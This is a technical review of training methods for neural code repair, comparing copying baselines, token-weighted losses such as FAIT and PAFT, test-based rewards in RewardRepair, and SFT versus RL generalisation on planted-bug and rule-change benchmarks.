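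BLEU is more informative where edits are larger. CodeReviewer is a code review model that works on a few lines of code at a time. On its refinement task, in which the model has to carry out a reviewer's request, copying the input unchanged scores 58.75 BLEU and matches none of the references exactly. T5 scores 77.03 and matches 15.08% of them, CodeT5 scores 80.82 and matches 24.41%, and CodeReviewer scores 82.61 and matches 30.32%. The two measures rank the models in the same order here. A BLEU score of 80 is far better than copying on this data but far worse than copying on CodeXGLUE's longer methods, so readers need the copying baseline to interpret the score.

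Few papers report a no-change baseline. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* claims that no paper in its sample did, which is slightly too strong, because the sample includes CodeReviewer, which reports one. The review also found that 15 of its 24 studies compared their models only with other neural networks or with nothing, and it recommends a no-change baseline for every paper on code refinement.

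Exact match cannot reveal copying either, since a copy and a wrong edit both count as failures. The review describes a measure called EditProgress that separates them. If the input is $k_1$ edit steps away from the reference and the output is $k_2$ steps away, then

$$\text{EditProgress} = \frac{k_1 - k_2}{k_1}$$

A copy scores zero on EditProgress. An output that gets one step closer to the reference when four were needed scores 25%, and one that moves away from it gets a negative score. Models can rank differently on EditProgress than on exact match. In one comparison of models that revised code without a reviewer's comment, the model with the highest EditProgress was not among the top three on exact match. An average near zero is ambiguous because helpful and harmful edits can cancel out, so it helps to count the copies as well.

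Tests that expose the bug catch unchanged copies, but a trivial baseline can still score well on them. Shirafuji and colleagues included a baseline that searched the training data for the most similar correct program for the same exercise and returned it. Because that program is already correct, the baseline scores 100% on pass@k without repairing the student's program.

### Samant's CodeT5-small

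The most extreme report of copying comes from Samant, who used a laptop's graphics card to fine-tune CodeT5-small on 52,364 pairs of CodeXGLUE's longer methods. CodeT5-small has 60.5 million parameters, about a quarter as many as CodeT5-base. The loss on held-out data fell to 0.076 and 94% of the outputs were valid Java, but exact match was 0% at every checkpoint. Samant reports that the model returned the buggy input verbatim in 80% of cases.

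The 80% figure is 8 of 10 inspected cases. If those ten were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 44% to 97%. Samant describes the copying as consistent across bug types and method lengths, but ten cases are too few to establish that. They are enough to rule out a rate as low as the 10.08% that Zhang and colleagues measured for CodeT5 on longer methods, because at that rate fewer than one in a million random samples of ten would contain eight or more copies.

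The dataset excludes pairs with syntax errors, so a program that copied every input would score close to 100% on validity. The model's 94%, which Samant takes as evidence that it learned Java's grammar, could therefore also come from copying. Validity had already reached 89% after half a pass through the data, as it would if the model had started copying early.

The 0% exact match is harder to explain. The 15–30% that Samant cites for larger models on similar tasks is too high for this dataset. *RAP-Gen* reported a record 15.84% on the longer methods in 2023, and CodeT5 reached 13.96% there without *RAP-Gen*'s additions. Still, the LSTM scored 2.5%. A model with a true success rate of around 12% would fail ten cases in a row more than a quarter of the time, but it would not plausibly also score zero at every checkpoint.

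**Model size.** Samant suggests that 60 million parameters are too few for the reasoning that repair requires. However, in *Using Transfer Learning for Code-Related Tasks*, a T5-small model of about the same size scored 11.85% on the longer methods, and 10.50% without general training. *TraceFixer* (2023) fine-tuned CodeT5-small itself on Python bugs and also gave it a record of each program's execution. The model's first answer fixed 63% of the bugs in one collection and 57% in another. These percentages are not comparable with Samant's because the bugs were different and the model had extra information, but they show that a model of this size can learn to repair some programs.

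*TraceFixer* also includes a test on other data, which Samant and Zhang and colleagues do not. On 20 real bugs from other software, the first answer from the model fine-tuned on the first collection fixed 10% (two bugs), compared with 63% in-domain. With ten answers per bug, the model fixed 50% of the real bugs and 87% in-domain. According to the paper, the real bugs occur in code that calls functions from elsewhere in a project or from other packages, while the training programs mainly used standard Python functions. The drop therefore does not necessarily mean that the model had learned a shortcut.

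Another of Samant's explanations is that replacing names with placeholders hides the meaning of a bug. A reader can see the mistake when `studentCount` appears where `courseCount` belongs, but it is much harder to see when `VAR_1` appears in place of `VAR_2`. This is a good reason to expect low scores from every model on the benchmark, but it cannot explain why Samant's model did worse than the others, which were also given placeholders.

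Missing information probably accounts for part of the difference in copy rates. The bug-fixing inputs used by Zhang and colleagues also contained a developer's description of the change and the surrounding code, and their published example has real names. With that help, CodeT5 matched 26.66% of the references on longer methods, nearly twice the 13.96% reported without it. In *Using Pre-Trained Models to Boost Code Review Automation*, adding a reviewer's comment roughly tripled the pre-trained T5 model's exact match, from about 4.5% to 14.08%. *RAP-Gen* instead supplied a similar earlier fix, which raised CodeT5's score to 15.84%, but a randomly chosen fix lowered it to 13.53%. Even with both real names and an instruction, CodeT5 still copied 29.28% of the methods in code review.

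The copying baseline on CodeXGLUE scores 0.000, so at most three of the 6,545 test pairs on longer methods can be identical. In the 5–8% of pairs that Samant considers effectively unchanged, the two versions must therefore almost always differ in some unimportant way, at least in the test data. If they were identical, a model that copied 80% of its inputs would get an exact match of about 4–6% just by copying. Pairs with unimportant differences teach a model to make pointless edits, not to copy verbatim. The earlier illustration in which 6% of the training pairs contained no change probably does not describe this benchmark.

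Samant also blames cross-entropy, and proposes training on whether the repaired program compiles and passes tests, which an earlier system called RewardRepair had already tried. A model can get a low cross-entropy loss by copying. But PLBART and CodeT5 were fine-tuned in the same way and copied only about 6–11% of the buggy methods, so the loss alone doesn't determine how much a model copies.

A short training run with small updates could well leave a model in the copying phase. Samant stopped after ten passes through the data, when the learning rate had fallen almost to zero. After ten passes, Ding and colleagues' model had only just finished its copying phase. CodeBERTER's last training stage lasted 100,000 updates of 16 examples each, or about 34 passes through the short methods. *GraphCodeBERT* (2020) used the same dataset with twice Samant's initial learning rate and twice the batch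 size. However, Ding and colleagues' model already got some repairs right after ten passes, even though it had no general training on code to build on.

Samant's exact match compares outputs with references character by character, so a single different space makes a repair fail, and Samant attributes the failure of one promising repair to formatting. Spacing may also explain the median normalised edit distance between outputs and references, which was 0.41 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). A model that mostly copies should have a lower distance, because the buggy methods themselves score 90.91 BLEU against the references. If the outputs and references were spaced differently, the distance would be large even for a copy, and exact match would be zero even for a perfect repair. Samant released the code and trained models, so anyone could check this by removing the spacing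 and rescoring the outputs.

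## Changing the loss: token weights and test results

CoditT5's edit plans change what the model writes, but its fine-tuning loss is still ordinary cross-entropy. Other researchers have changed the loss. One approach runs the model's repairs during training and scales the loss by the result. Another gives some tokens of the reference answer more weight than others.

### Scaling the loss by test results

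Cross-entropy can give a broken patch a lower loss than a correct one. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2022), in *Neural Program Repair with Execution-based Backpropagation*, give the example of a Java bug that the developer fixed by replacing `-dim / 2` with `-0.5 * dim`. One generated patch used `-d * dim`, which did not compile because no variable `d` exists. It differed from the developer's version in only one token, so its loss was only 0.116. Another patch used `-dim / 2d`, which is equivalent to the developer's fix, but it differed in three tokens and its loss was 0.422.

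Their system, RewardRepair, first trains a transformer with ordinary cross-entropy on about 3.5 million pairs of buggy and fixed code. A second stage uses 123 bugs from projects with working compilers and tests. The model writes a patch for each bug, and the patch goes through up to four checks, called discriminators, stopping at the first failure. The difference check compares the patch with the buggy code, because Ye and colleagues found that repair models regularly return that code unchanged. The compilability check runs the compiler, and the plausibility check runs the developers' tests. The regression check runs additional tests that a tool generated from the correct program, to catch patches that break something else. The checks return a reward $R$, and RewardRepair then trains on $(1-R)L$, where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss against the developer's patch.

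| Outcome | Reward $R$ | Loss multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the buggy code | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| Changed, but does not compile | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Compiles, but fails the developers' tests | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Passes the developers' tests only | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Passes the generated tests too | 0.6 | 0.4 |

For any one bug, the multiplier changes the size of the update but not its direction. If the loss is the same, training raises the probability of the developer's tokens 3.5 times as strongly after a copy as after a patch that passed everything. The copy becomes less likely only because the developer's version becomes more likely. Training also moves the model away from a correct patch that is worded differently from the developer's, but more slowly.

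When told where each bug was, RewardRepair correctly repaired 207 of 901 bugs in four Java collections, compared with 193 after the first stage alone. The number rose in all four collections, and the 123 training bugs came from a fifth. Ye and colleagues attribute this small gain to the new loss, since 123 examples are very few next to 3.5 million. But they did not compare RewardRepair with a model trained on the same 123 bugs with the ordinary loss, so the extra examples could account for some of the 14 additional repairs.

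The count is also a poor measure of copying, because RewardRepair generated 200 candidates for each bug. A copy took up only one of them, which left 199 for real changes.

### More weight on decisive tokens

Ye and colleagues had so few bugs for the second stage because they could not compile the programs in their large datasets. Token weights avoid this problem, since they need only the text of the programs.

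*FAIT* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses token weights to train models that write code from a description. The paper examines the HumanEval problems that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a large open model, got wrong. In 34.5% of them (about 10 of 29), the program was mostly right but had an error in a critical place, such as a loop that started at `len(word) - 1` instead of `len(word) - 2`.

To find such places in the training data, a stronger model writes a subtly wrong version of each correct program. FAIT marks the tokens that differ between the two versions, along with the rest of their lines. The marked tokens in the correct program get the weight

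$$w = 2 - \left|\frac{\bar H_c - \bar H_a}{\bar H_c + \bar H_a}\right|$$

and all other tokens get a weight of 1. Here $\bar H_c$ and $\bar H_a$ are the average probabilities that the model gives to the marked tokens in the correct and the wrong version, with the differing tokens themselves counted double. If the averages are equal, the model cannot tell the versions apart and the weight is 2. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 1.2. Because of the absolute value, the weight is also 1.2 if they are 0.1 and 0.9, so a model that firmly prefers the wrong version gets little extra correction.

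Fan and colleagues trained seven models with 6.7 to 7 billion parameters for one pass through the data. The models had already been instruction-tuned, several of them on the same data. The table shows pass@1 for two of them. MBPP is a set of short Python tasks, and BigCodeBench has longer ones that use many software libraries.

| Model | Further training | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench, hard subset |
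|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemCoder-S | None | 79.3% | 79.6% | 48.5% | 16.9% |
| | Ordinary SFT | 79.9% | 80.7% | 47.1% | 16.2% |
| | FAIT | 83.5% | 83.1% | 48.9% | 20.3% |
| CodeLlama-Instruct | None | 36.0% | 56.1% | 25.7% | 4.1% |
| | Ordinary SFT | 39.0% | 61.1% | 26.5% | 4.1% |
| | FAIT | 47.0% | 61.9% | 29.0% | 4.7% |

Many of the individual gains are small. With FAIT, SemCoder-S solved six more HumanEval problems than with ordinary SFT, and five more problems on the hard subset of BigCodeBench than with no further training. It is more convincing that FAIT beat ordinary SFT for all seven models on all four of these test sets. Its average relative gain over the original models was 6.9%.

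The wrong programs also give FAIT information that ordinary SFT lacks. Fan and colleagues therefore tried the same pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. FAIT did 4.2% better on average, so the choice of loss seems to matter as well as the extra data. In a separate test on HumanEval, they gave the marked tokens a constant weight of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5. The varying weight did better than all of these constants, the best of which was 2.

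### More weight on copied tokens

*PAFT* does the opposite for program repair, to prevent over-editing. In one example, a Java bug required changing `break` to `continue`. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B rewrote the surrounding logic and failed the tests. After ordinary SFT, it fixed the bug but also added an unnecessary check for empty values. After PAFT, it changed only that one word.

The method matches each buggy program with its fixed version. Tokens of the fixed program that fall within a matching stretch get a weight $w_t$ of 2, and the rest get 1. With $\ell_t$ as the ordinary loss on token $t$, the new loss is

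$$L = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,\ell_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

In the earlier 100-token example, the three changed tokens now carry 1.5% of the weight instead of 3%. The copier's loss falls from 0.148 to 0.080, so copying looks even better by this measure.

PAFT makes two other changes to ordinary SFT. Its loss covers the prompt, including the buggy program, as well as the answer. It also uses a curriculum in which each pass through the data goes from the smallest edits to the largest.

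The training data were 1,535 pairs of programs for problems ranging from introductory exercises to programming contests. The evaluation used Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects, and HumanEval-Java, a set of single buggy functions. Edit distance here means the average number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced in patches that passed the tests.

| Test set and model | Pass@1, no fine-tuning | Pass@1, SFT | Pass@1, PAFT | Edit distance, SFT | Edit distance, PAFT |
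|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J, Qwen3-8B | 9.7% | 10.2% | 13.0% | 101.8 | 68.6 |
| Defects4J, OpenCoder-8B | 7.9% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 110.2 | 78.8 |
| Defects4J, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5.8% | 6.1% | 10.1% | 93.5 | 80.7 |
| HumanEval-Java, Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 51.3% | 57.3% | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| HumanEval-Java, OpenCoder-8B | 30.9% | 33.0% | 50.4% | 100.4 | 74.2 |
| HumanEval-Java, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 11.0% | 19.1% | 21.7% | 112.8 | 103.3 |

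The largest relative gain over SFT was 65.6%, with DeepSeek-Coder rising from 6.1% to 10.1% on Defects4J. Pass@1 rose and edit distance fell in all six comparisons, which used benchmarks other than the source of the training data. However, each model's average edit distance covers only the bugs it repaired, so the averages come from different sets of bugs. They also can't show how often a model copies the program verbatim, because an unchanged program fails the tests and is left out.

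*PAFT* also compares its method with AdaPatcher on Defects4J, using the same DeepSeek-Coder model for both. AdaPatcher, from *Less is More* (2025), first marks the faulty lines and then repairs them with as few changes as possible. Its training includes a DPO stage and about 52,000 preference examples. It reached a pass@1 of 5.9%, compared with 10.1% for PAFT, and its average edit distance was 112.4, compared with 80.7. AdaPatcher preserved slightly more of the original code, as 79.3% of the lines in its patches also appeared in the buggy program, compared with 76.3% for PAFT. Asking the original model for a minimal change raised its pass@1 from 5.8% to 8.3%, a higher score than either AdaPatcher or ordinary SFT achieved, but did not make the edits smaller.

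### What the weights contributed

The gain over SFT has three possible sources, which an ablation on DeepSeek-Coder and Defects4J adds one at a time.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 6.1% | 18.9% | 93.5 |
| With loss on the prompt | 7.4% | 25.6% | 105.0 |
| With the curriculum as well | 8.3% | 26.4% | 111.2 |
| With double weight on copied tokens as well (PAFT) | 10.1% | 26.4% | 80.7 |

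The token weights accounted for 1.8 of the 4 points gained in pass@1, though their share might differ if they had been added first. They did not change pass@10, so they seem to have helped the model more reliably produce fixes that it could already find in ten attempts.

The smaller edits depended on a combination of changes. With double weight on copied tokens and no loss on the prompt, pass@1 was still 9.8%, but the edit distance was 112.2, worse than after ordinary SFT.

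The ablation also varied the weight on copied tokens while keeping the other two changes. Pass@1 was 7.3% with a weight of 0, 8.3% with 1, 10.1% with 2 and 8.2% with 4. A weight of 0, which removes the answer's copied tokens from the loss, lowered pass@1 and raised the edit distance from 111.2 to 120.2. If easy copying prevents a model from learning to repair, removing those tokens should have helped. The test is imperfect because the model still trained on the buggy program in the prompt.

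Another experiment casts some doubt on the value of that prompt loss. In *Can It Edit?*, Cassano, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the base version of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 22,602 Python edits, each with an instruction. They tested it on CanItEdit, their benchmark of 105 hand-written editing tasks. With loss only on the edited program, pass@1 was 41.6%, compared with 40.5% when the loss also covered the prompt. ExcessCode, which measures changed lines that the tests never run, was lower, at 0.26 compared with 0.43. Both differences are small, and the ExcessCode difference is within the margin of error.

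The two experiments therefore give conflicting pass@1 results, possibly because they used different amounts of data. A model trained on only 1,535 examples may benefit from the extra practice on code in the prompts, while 22,602 examples may provide enough practice without it.

### Why opposite weights can both help

FAIT is for writing code from a description, while PAFT is for repairing existing programs. A model that works from a description has no program to copy, and one wrong index can make a nearly perfect solution fail. A repair model already has most of the right answer in its input, so any unnecessary change could break working code.

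When repairing code, PLBART and CodeT5 often returned it unchanged, while the models in *PAFT* tended to rewrite too much. The training data may have contributed to this difference. Code edits in Zhang and colleagues' data averaged about 12 tokens, whereas the programs in PAFT's training pairs differ by an average of 16.7 added or deleted lines. Giving copied tokens more weight should help a model that rewrites correct code and harm one that already copies too much.

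The weights also change which probabilities minimise the loss. Suppose again that the reference keeps a token in 97 of 100 cases that the model cannot distinguish. If kept tokens have a weight of $w$ and changed tokens a weight of 1, the best probability for keeping the token is (ignoring the normalisation)

$$p = \frac{0.97\,w}{0.97\,w + 0.03}$$

When the true probability that a token is kept is 0.97, doubling the weight of kept tokens raises the predicted probability that minimizes the loss from 0.97 to about 0.985, and doubling the weight of changed tokens lowers it to about 0.942. The weighted loss is therefore not proper, since its minimum is not at the true probabilities. When the input makes the right token certain, the weights do not move the minimum and affect only the path towards it.

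The decoding method may matter too. Fan and colleagues used greedy decoding, but *PAFT* drew random samples. In the earlier example, raising the probability of each repeated token from 0.99 to 0.995 would increase the share of samples without copying errors from 38% to 61%. This kind of improvement would raise pass@1 more than pass@10, which fits the ablation. If it is the main benefit, greedy decoding might provide much of it without any new weights.

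A direct test would train the same models on the same repair pairs with three settings: double weight on changed tokens, double weight on copied tokens, and equal weights. It would need several random seeds, because the differences are only a few points, and should include both a model that tends to copy and one that tends to rewrite. Besides pass@1, it should count unchanged copies and compare edit distances on bugs that all versions repaired. PAFT's ablation did not include the most useful value, a weight of 0.5 on copied tokens, which would have given changed tokens twice as much weight.

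Such a test could not use FAIT's formula unchanged. If a copying model assigns probability 0.01 to the correct token and 0.99 to the buggy one, the weight is $2 - 0.98 = 1.02$, which is almost no emphasis. A constant weight of 2 would avoid this. Reinforcement learning is another option, since the reward can include the size of the edit.

### Weights based on the model's confidence

Some newer methods choose weights using only the probabilities that the model gives to the reference tokens, without comparing two programs. Their main evidence comes from mathematics.

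*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats SFT as reinforcement learning that rewards only the reference answer, much as *Diversity or Precision?* does. This reward is multiplied by $1/p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that answer, so improbable answers can cause very large updates. Wu and colleagues blame these updates for poor generalisation. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels the factor by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability. The loss becomes $-p\log p$, where $p is now the token's probability and the first $p$ is treated as a constant when computing the gradient. On five mathematics benchmarks, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was 15.9% before fine-tuning, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT.

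Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, reduce the weight of both very easy and very hard tokens. Their method, TrimSFT, uses the gap $\Delta$ between the model's raw score for the reference token and its score for the strongest rival:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{(\Delta - 1.5)^2}{2 \times 0.8^2}\right)$$

TrimSFT had the best average on five of six models. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B it scored 31.8%, compared with 29.3% for DFT and 15.5% for SFT in the same experiment. Focal loss, which gives improbable tokens more weight, scored 3.3%, below the 14.6% of the model without fine-tuning.

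The failure of focal loss is consistent with FAIT's success, because the two emphasise different tokens. Focal loss emphasises any improbable token, including those in a written solution that are improbable just because the writer phrased something unusually. FAIT emphasises only the tokens where a correct program differs from a similar wrong one, and at most doubles their weight.

Wu and colleagues also report gains in code generation, but neither they nor Jia and colleagues tested repair. Improbable tokens are more of a concern in repair, because they are often the edit itself when a model tends to copy. The next table shows the copier from the 100-token example, assuming that a single rival token holds the remaining probability at each position. The last column gives the changed tokens' share of the gradient on the correct tokens' scores, where each token contributes its weight times $1-p$.

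| Loss on the answer | Weight of a repeated token | Weight of a changed token | Share of gradient from changed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Double weight on changes | 1 | 2 | 86% |
| PAFT | 2 | 1 | 60% |
| Focal loss (simplest form) | 0.01 | 0.99 | Over 99% |
| DFT | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3% |
| TrimSFT | 0.0006 | Almost 0 | Almost 0% |

PAFT weakens the training signal for edits only moderately, while DFT removes most of it. Under DFT, a token's contribution is $p(1-p)$, which is the same at 0.01 as at 0.99 and largest at 0.5. If a model already assigns a fix a fairly high probability, it would continue to learn the fix, but if it has settled into copying, training would do little to change that.

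## Training on planted bugs: near-perfect on familiar kinds, poor on new ones

PAFT improved repair on benchmarks other than the source of its training data, but narrow training can also reduce performance on other benchmarks. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted bugs in working programs, trained a model to repair them, and tested it on the same kinds of bug and on new ones. After SFT, the model repaired 93.2% of programs with familiar kinds of bug but only 45.8% of those with new kinds. It also became much worse at writing programs from scratch.

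### Counting unnecessary changes

When researchers plant a bug themselves, they know how small the repair can be, because undoing the bug is enough. Zhu and colleagues first used planted bugs to measure over-editing in existing models. They made 400 repair tasks from BigCodeBench by planting one or two bugs in each correct solution and keeping only versions that failed the tests. In half of the tasks, changing a single token restores the original.

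Let $C$ be the corrupted program, $G$ the original and $M$ the model's repair. The distance $d$ between two programs is the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer program. The excess edit is then

$$E(M) = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

In a 100-token function with one wrong token, a repair that replaces 11 tokens has an excess of 0.10. The study also reports added cognitive complexity, a score for extra branches and nesting. It averages both measures over only the repairs that pass the tests.

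Developers' judgements agree well with the excess edit. Three developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs. Where a majority had a preference, they found the repair with the lower excess easier to review in 94.8% of cases. In a separate check of 100 working repairs with a high excess, 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were reasonable alternative fixes, and four were unclear.

Over-editing was common in models from the first half of 2026. When given a bug with a one-line fix, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks that no test required. Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the average excess was 0.195. Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request lowered the excess to 0.131 and raised average pass@1 from 81.5% to 83.7%, so many models can evidently make smaller repairs than they do by default.

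### Four ways to train on the same bugs

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 4,141 corrupted programs from a dataset called DeepCoder. Each program had one to ten bugs, drawn from 14 types, such as `<` in place of `<=`, a reversed sort order or a number that was off by one. They then tested the model on the same types of bugs and on 20 other types, such as `break` in place of `continue` or `any` in place of `all`.

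In ordinary SFT, the reference answer was the original program, so the model always saw a minimal repair. Rejection-sampled SFT (rSFT) used generated repairs as references. For each program, the researchers generated eight candidates, discarded those that failed the tests, and kept the three with the smallest edits. DPO trained the model to prefer the working candidate with the smallest edit over the one with the largest. In RL, the model wrote 16 repairs per program and received a reward for each based on its test results and edit size.

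The last column below is the score on LiveCodeBench, where models write programs from a description. The original model scored 32.6%.

| Training | Pass@1, familiar bugs | Excess edit | Added complexity | Pass@1, new bugs | Excess edit | Added complexity | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 93.2% | 0.002 | 0.000 | 45.8% | −0.008 | 0.006 | 17.7% |
| rSFT | 78.2% | 0.100 | 0.435 | 78.0% | 0.107 | 0.501 | 25.7% |
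| DPO | 75.2% | 0.021 | 0.113 | 78.7% | 0.092 | 0.348 | 28.0% |
| RL | 80.2% | 0.046 | 0.112 | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 | 33.2% |

The new bugs do not seem to be harder, since the other three methods did about as well on them as on the familiar ones. Duplicated programs probably do not explain SFT's drop either, because a model that remembered the correct program from training could use it to repair both kinds of bug. Forgetting may explain the drop, and the fall on LiveCodeBench makes this more plausible.

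This table lacks the original model's repair scores, but a second experiment includes them. That experiment used exactly one bug per program in both training and testing.

| Training | Pass@1 | Excess edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.089 |
| SFT | 39.0% | −0.001 |
| rSFT | 75.8% | 0.061 |
| DPO | 64.0% | 0.013 |
| RL | 75.3% | 0.024 |

SFT nearly halved the model's success rate. RL left it almost unchanged and made the repairs smaller, so RL's good result on new bugs mostly reflects a skill the model already had. The test programs came from BigCodeBench instead of DeepCoder, and the paper does not specify which types of bug they contained, so some of the drop after SFT may come from the change of programs.

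### What the SFT model seems to have learned

The most likely explanation is that SFT taught the model to recognise the 14 types of bug in its training data and undo them. Its working repairs of familiar bugs were almost exactly as small as the reference repairs. It had also seen many examples of each type. If the number of bugs per program was spread evenly between one and ten, the training data contained about 23,000 planted bugs, or about 1,600 per type, and the model went through them three times.

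A model can spot many of these bugs without understanding the program. For example, a list of results that starts as `[0]` instead of `[]` looks odd in almost any program. Fourteen such rules are probably much shorter than a general method for finding bugs, so a learner would adopt them first under Marty and colleagues' account.

Zhu and colleagues do not test this explanation directly. One way would be to split the scores on new bugs by type, because some of the 20 types resemble the training bugs. One type swaps `min` and `max`, and the training bugs already included replacing a function with a similar one, with `max` and `min` as an example. Two others move the end of a loop or an index by one, which is also close to what the model saw in training. If the SFT model succeeded mainly on these types, it probably learned specific reversals, and its score on truly unfamiliar bugs would be below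 45.8%.

The failed repairs would also show how the model handles unfamiliar bugs. If it doesn't detect the bug, it would probably return the program unchanged. It might also "undo" a familiar bug that isn't there, for example by changing a correct `<` to `<=`. The average edit sizes can't distinguish these cases because, as with PAFT, they leave out failed repairs.

The negative excess on new bugs has a more ordinary explanation, which is that some planted changes are harmless and don't need to be reversed. For example, replacing `list.append(x)` with `list.extend([x])`, one of the 20 new types, has no effect on the result. If a program contains this change and a real bug, a model can pass the tests by fixing only the bug. Of the SFT model's working repairs on new bugs, 21.3% changed fewer tokens than the reference, compared with 8.5% across all the methods. The excess was much closer to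 zero in the experiment with one bug per program, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

### Rewarding small repairs that work

Like PRepair, another 2026 system, Zhu and colleagues' RL method rewards small edits as well as correct ones. A repair that fails the tests or is not valid Python gets a reward of −0.2, and a working repair gets

$$r(M) = 0.1 - E(M)$$

A minimal repair gets a reward of 0.1, while a working repair with an excess of 0.2 gets −0.1. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 gets a lower reward than a broken one. Training compares the reward for each of the 16 repairs with the average for that program.

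The next table shows what happened on new bugs when the researchers changed the reward.

| Reward | Pass@1 | Excess edit | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit size and cognitive complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |
| Correctness and edit size (full reward) | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

Rewarding only correctness produced the largest edits and the lowest pass@1, although the gap of 4.7 points on 400 programs could be partly chance. Penalising cognitive complexity led to more complex repairs than the full reward did. Zhu and colleagues suspect the measure is too coarse for such small bugs.

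The reward for edit size alone produced a good result, so it probably still gave broken repairs −0.2 and omitted only the 0.1 bonus for working ones. If it had ignored the tests completely, RL should have taught the model to copy, because an unchanged copy has the lowest possible excess. Zhu and colleagues attribute the high pass@1 to the dataset, in which correct solutions are also minimal.

They conclude that minimal editing is more a preference than a new coding skill. They support this by repeating the RL training with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. The largest version they tried repaired 79.7% of the programs with new bugs, with an excess of 0.051, and kept the original LiveCodeBench score.

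The preference carried over to real Java bugs in Defects4J, even though all the training bugs were artificial and in Python. On bugs within a single method, RL reduced the average edit size in working repairs from 51.9 to 35.3 tokens for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 40.3 to 34.5 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Their success rates stayed low and hardly changed, from 7.4% to 7.0% and from 14.9% to 14.5%. Zhu and colleagues report no Defects4J results for SFT, so it is unclear whether SFT would do as much damage there.

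### Is supervised fine-tuning to blame?

The contrast between SFT and RL in Zhu and colleagues' study resembles an influential earlier result. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt included the new rules.

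SFT made the model worse under the new rules in both tasks, while RL made it better. In the text version of the navigation task, the share of correct steps fell from 80.8% to 1.3% with SFT and rose to 91.8% with RL. In the text version of the card game, success fell from 11.5% to 3.4% with SFT and rose to 15.0% with RL. The pattern was the same when the model had to read the cards or landmarks from images, and when the cards were a different colour or the navigation task used a different city.

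The RL runs all started from a model that had already had some SFT. Without it, RL on the card game failed because the model gave long, rambling answers that the reward procedure could not score. A model that had too much SFT kept applying the training rule even after RL. RL raised the card-game score under the new rules by 5.99 percentage points when the model could check its answer ten times, but by only 0.48 points when it could check once.

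In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Lin, Sang and colleagues reproduced the failure and traced much of it to the training prompts. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. During training, the Sokoban prompt always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", so the model could ignore those names in the prompt and still get every answer right. When the prompt later renamed the moves as numbers, the model kept writing the old words.

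To check this explanation, Lin and colleagues gave models a prompt that asked for numbers, but the puzzle accepted only the old words. A model that followed the prompt would fail, but a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 93% of the puzzles. They then replaced the four moves with random words in every training example and explained each word in the prompt. They also tried training on worked reasoning instead of bare answers. The table shows the Qwen model's success rates on Sokoban.

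| Training | Familiar puzzles | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid and two boxes | Numbers requested, old words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 0% |
| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 3% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 40% | 0% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% | 0% |

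Varied prompts solved the problem with renamed moves but did not help with harder puzzles, which required examples of reasoning. A fixed prompt also does not explain every failure. In the card game, the Qwen model scored 23% under a new rule that counted face cards as 5, but only 1% when the prompt stated a new rule and the old one still applied, so it was not simply ignoring the instruction.

These results show that SFT can transfer well, but they are weaker evidence that it is as good as RL. The reasoning examples came from a larger model after RL training on the same tasks, so this version of SFT benefited indirectly from RL. The RL baseline was also sometimes poor. With a Llama model, it solved only 43% of the familiar Sokoban puzzles, so it is not surprising that SFT did better on the new ones.

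Later work also finds that the result depends on the details of training. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) reports that SFT models did much worse on simple tool-use tasks when both the format and the content were new, but not when only the content was. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that during training on long reasoning, scores on other kinds of task fell at first and then rose above the original model's, so stopping early can make SFT look worse than it is. More training does not always help, though, because in Lin and colleagues' experiments with bare answers, success under new instructions usually rose briefly and then collapsed. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found RL less prone than SFT to copying frequent combinations from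 the training data.

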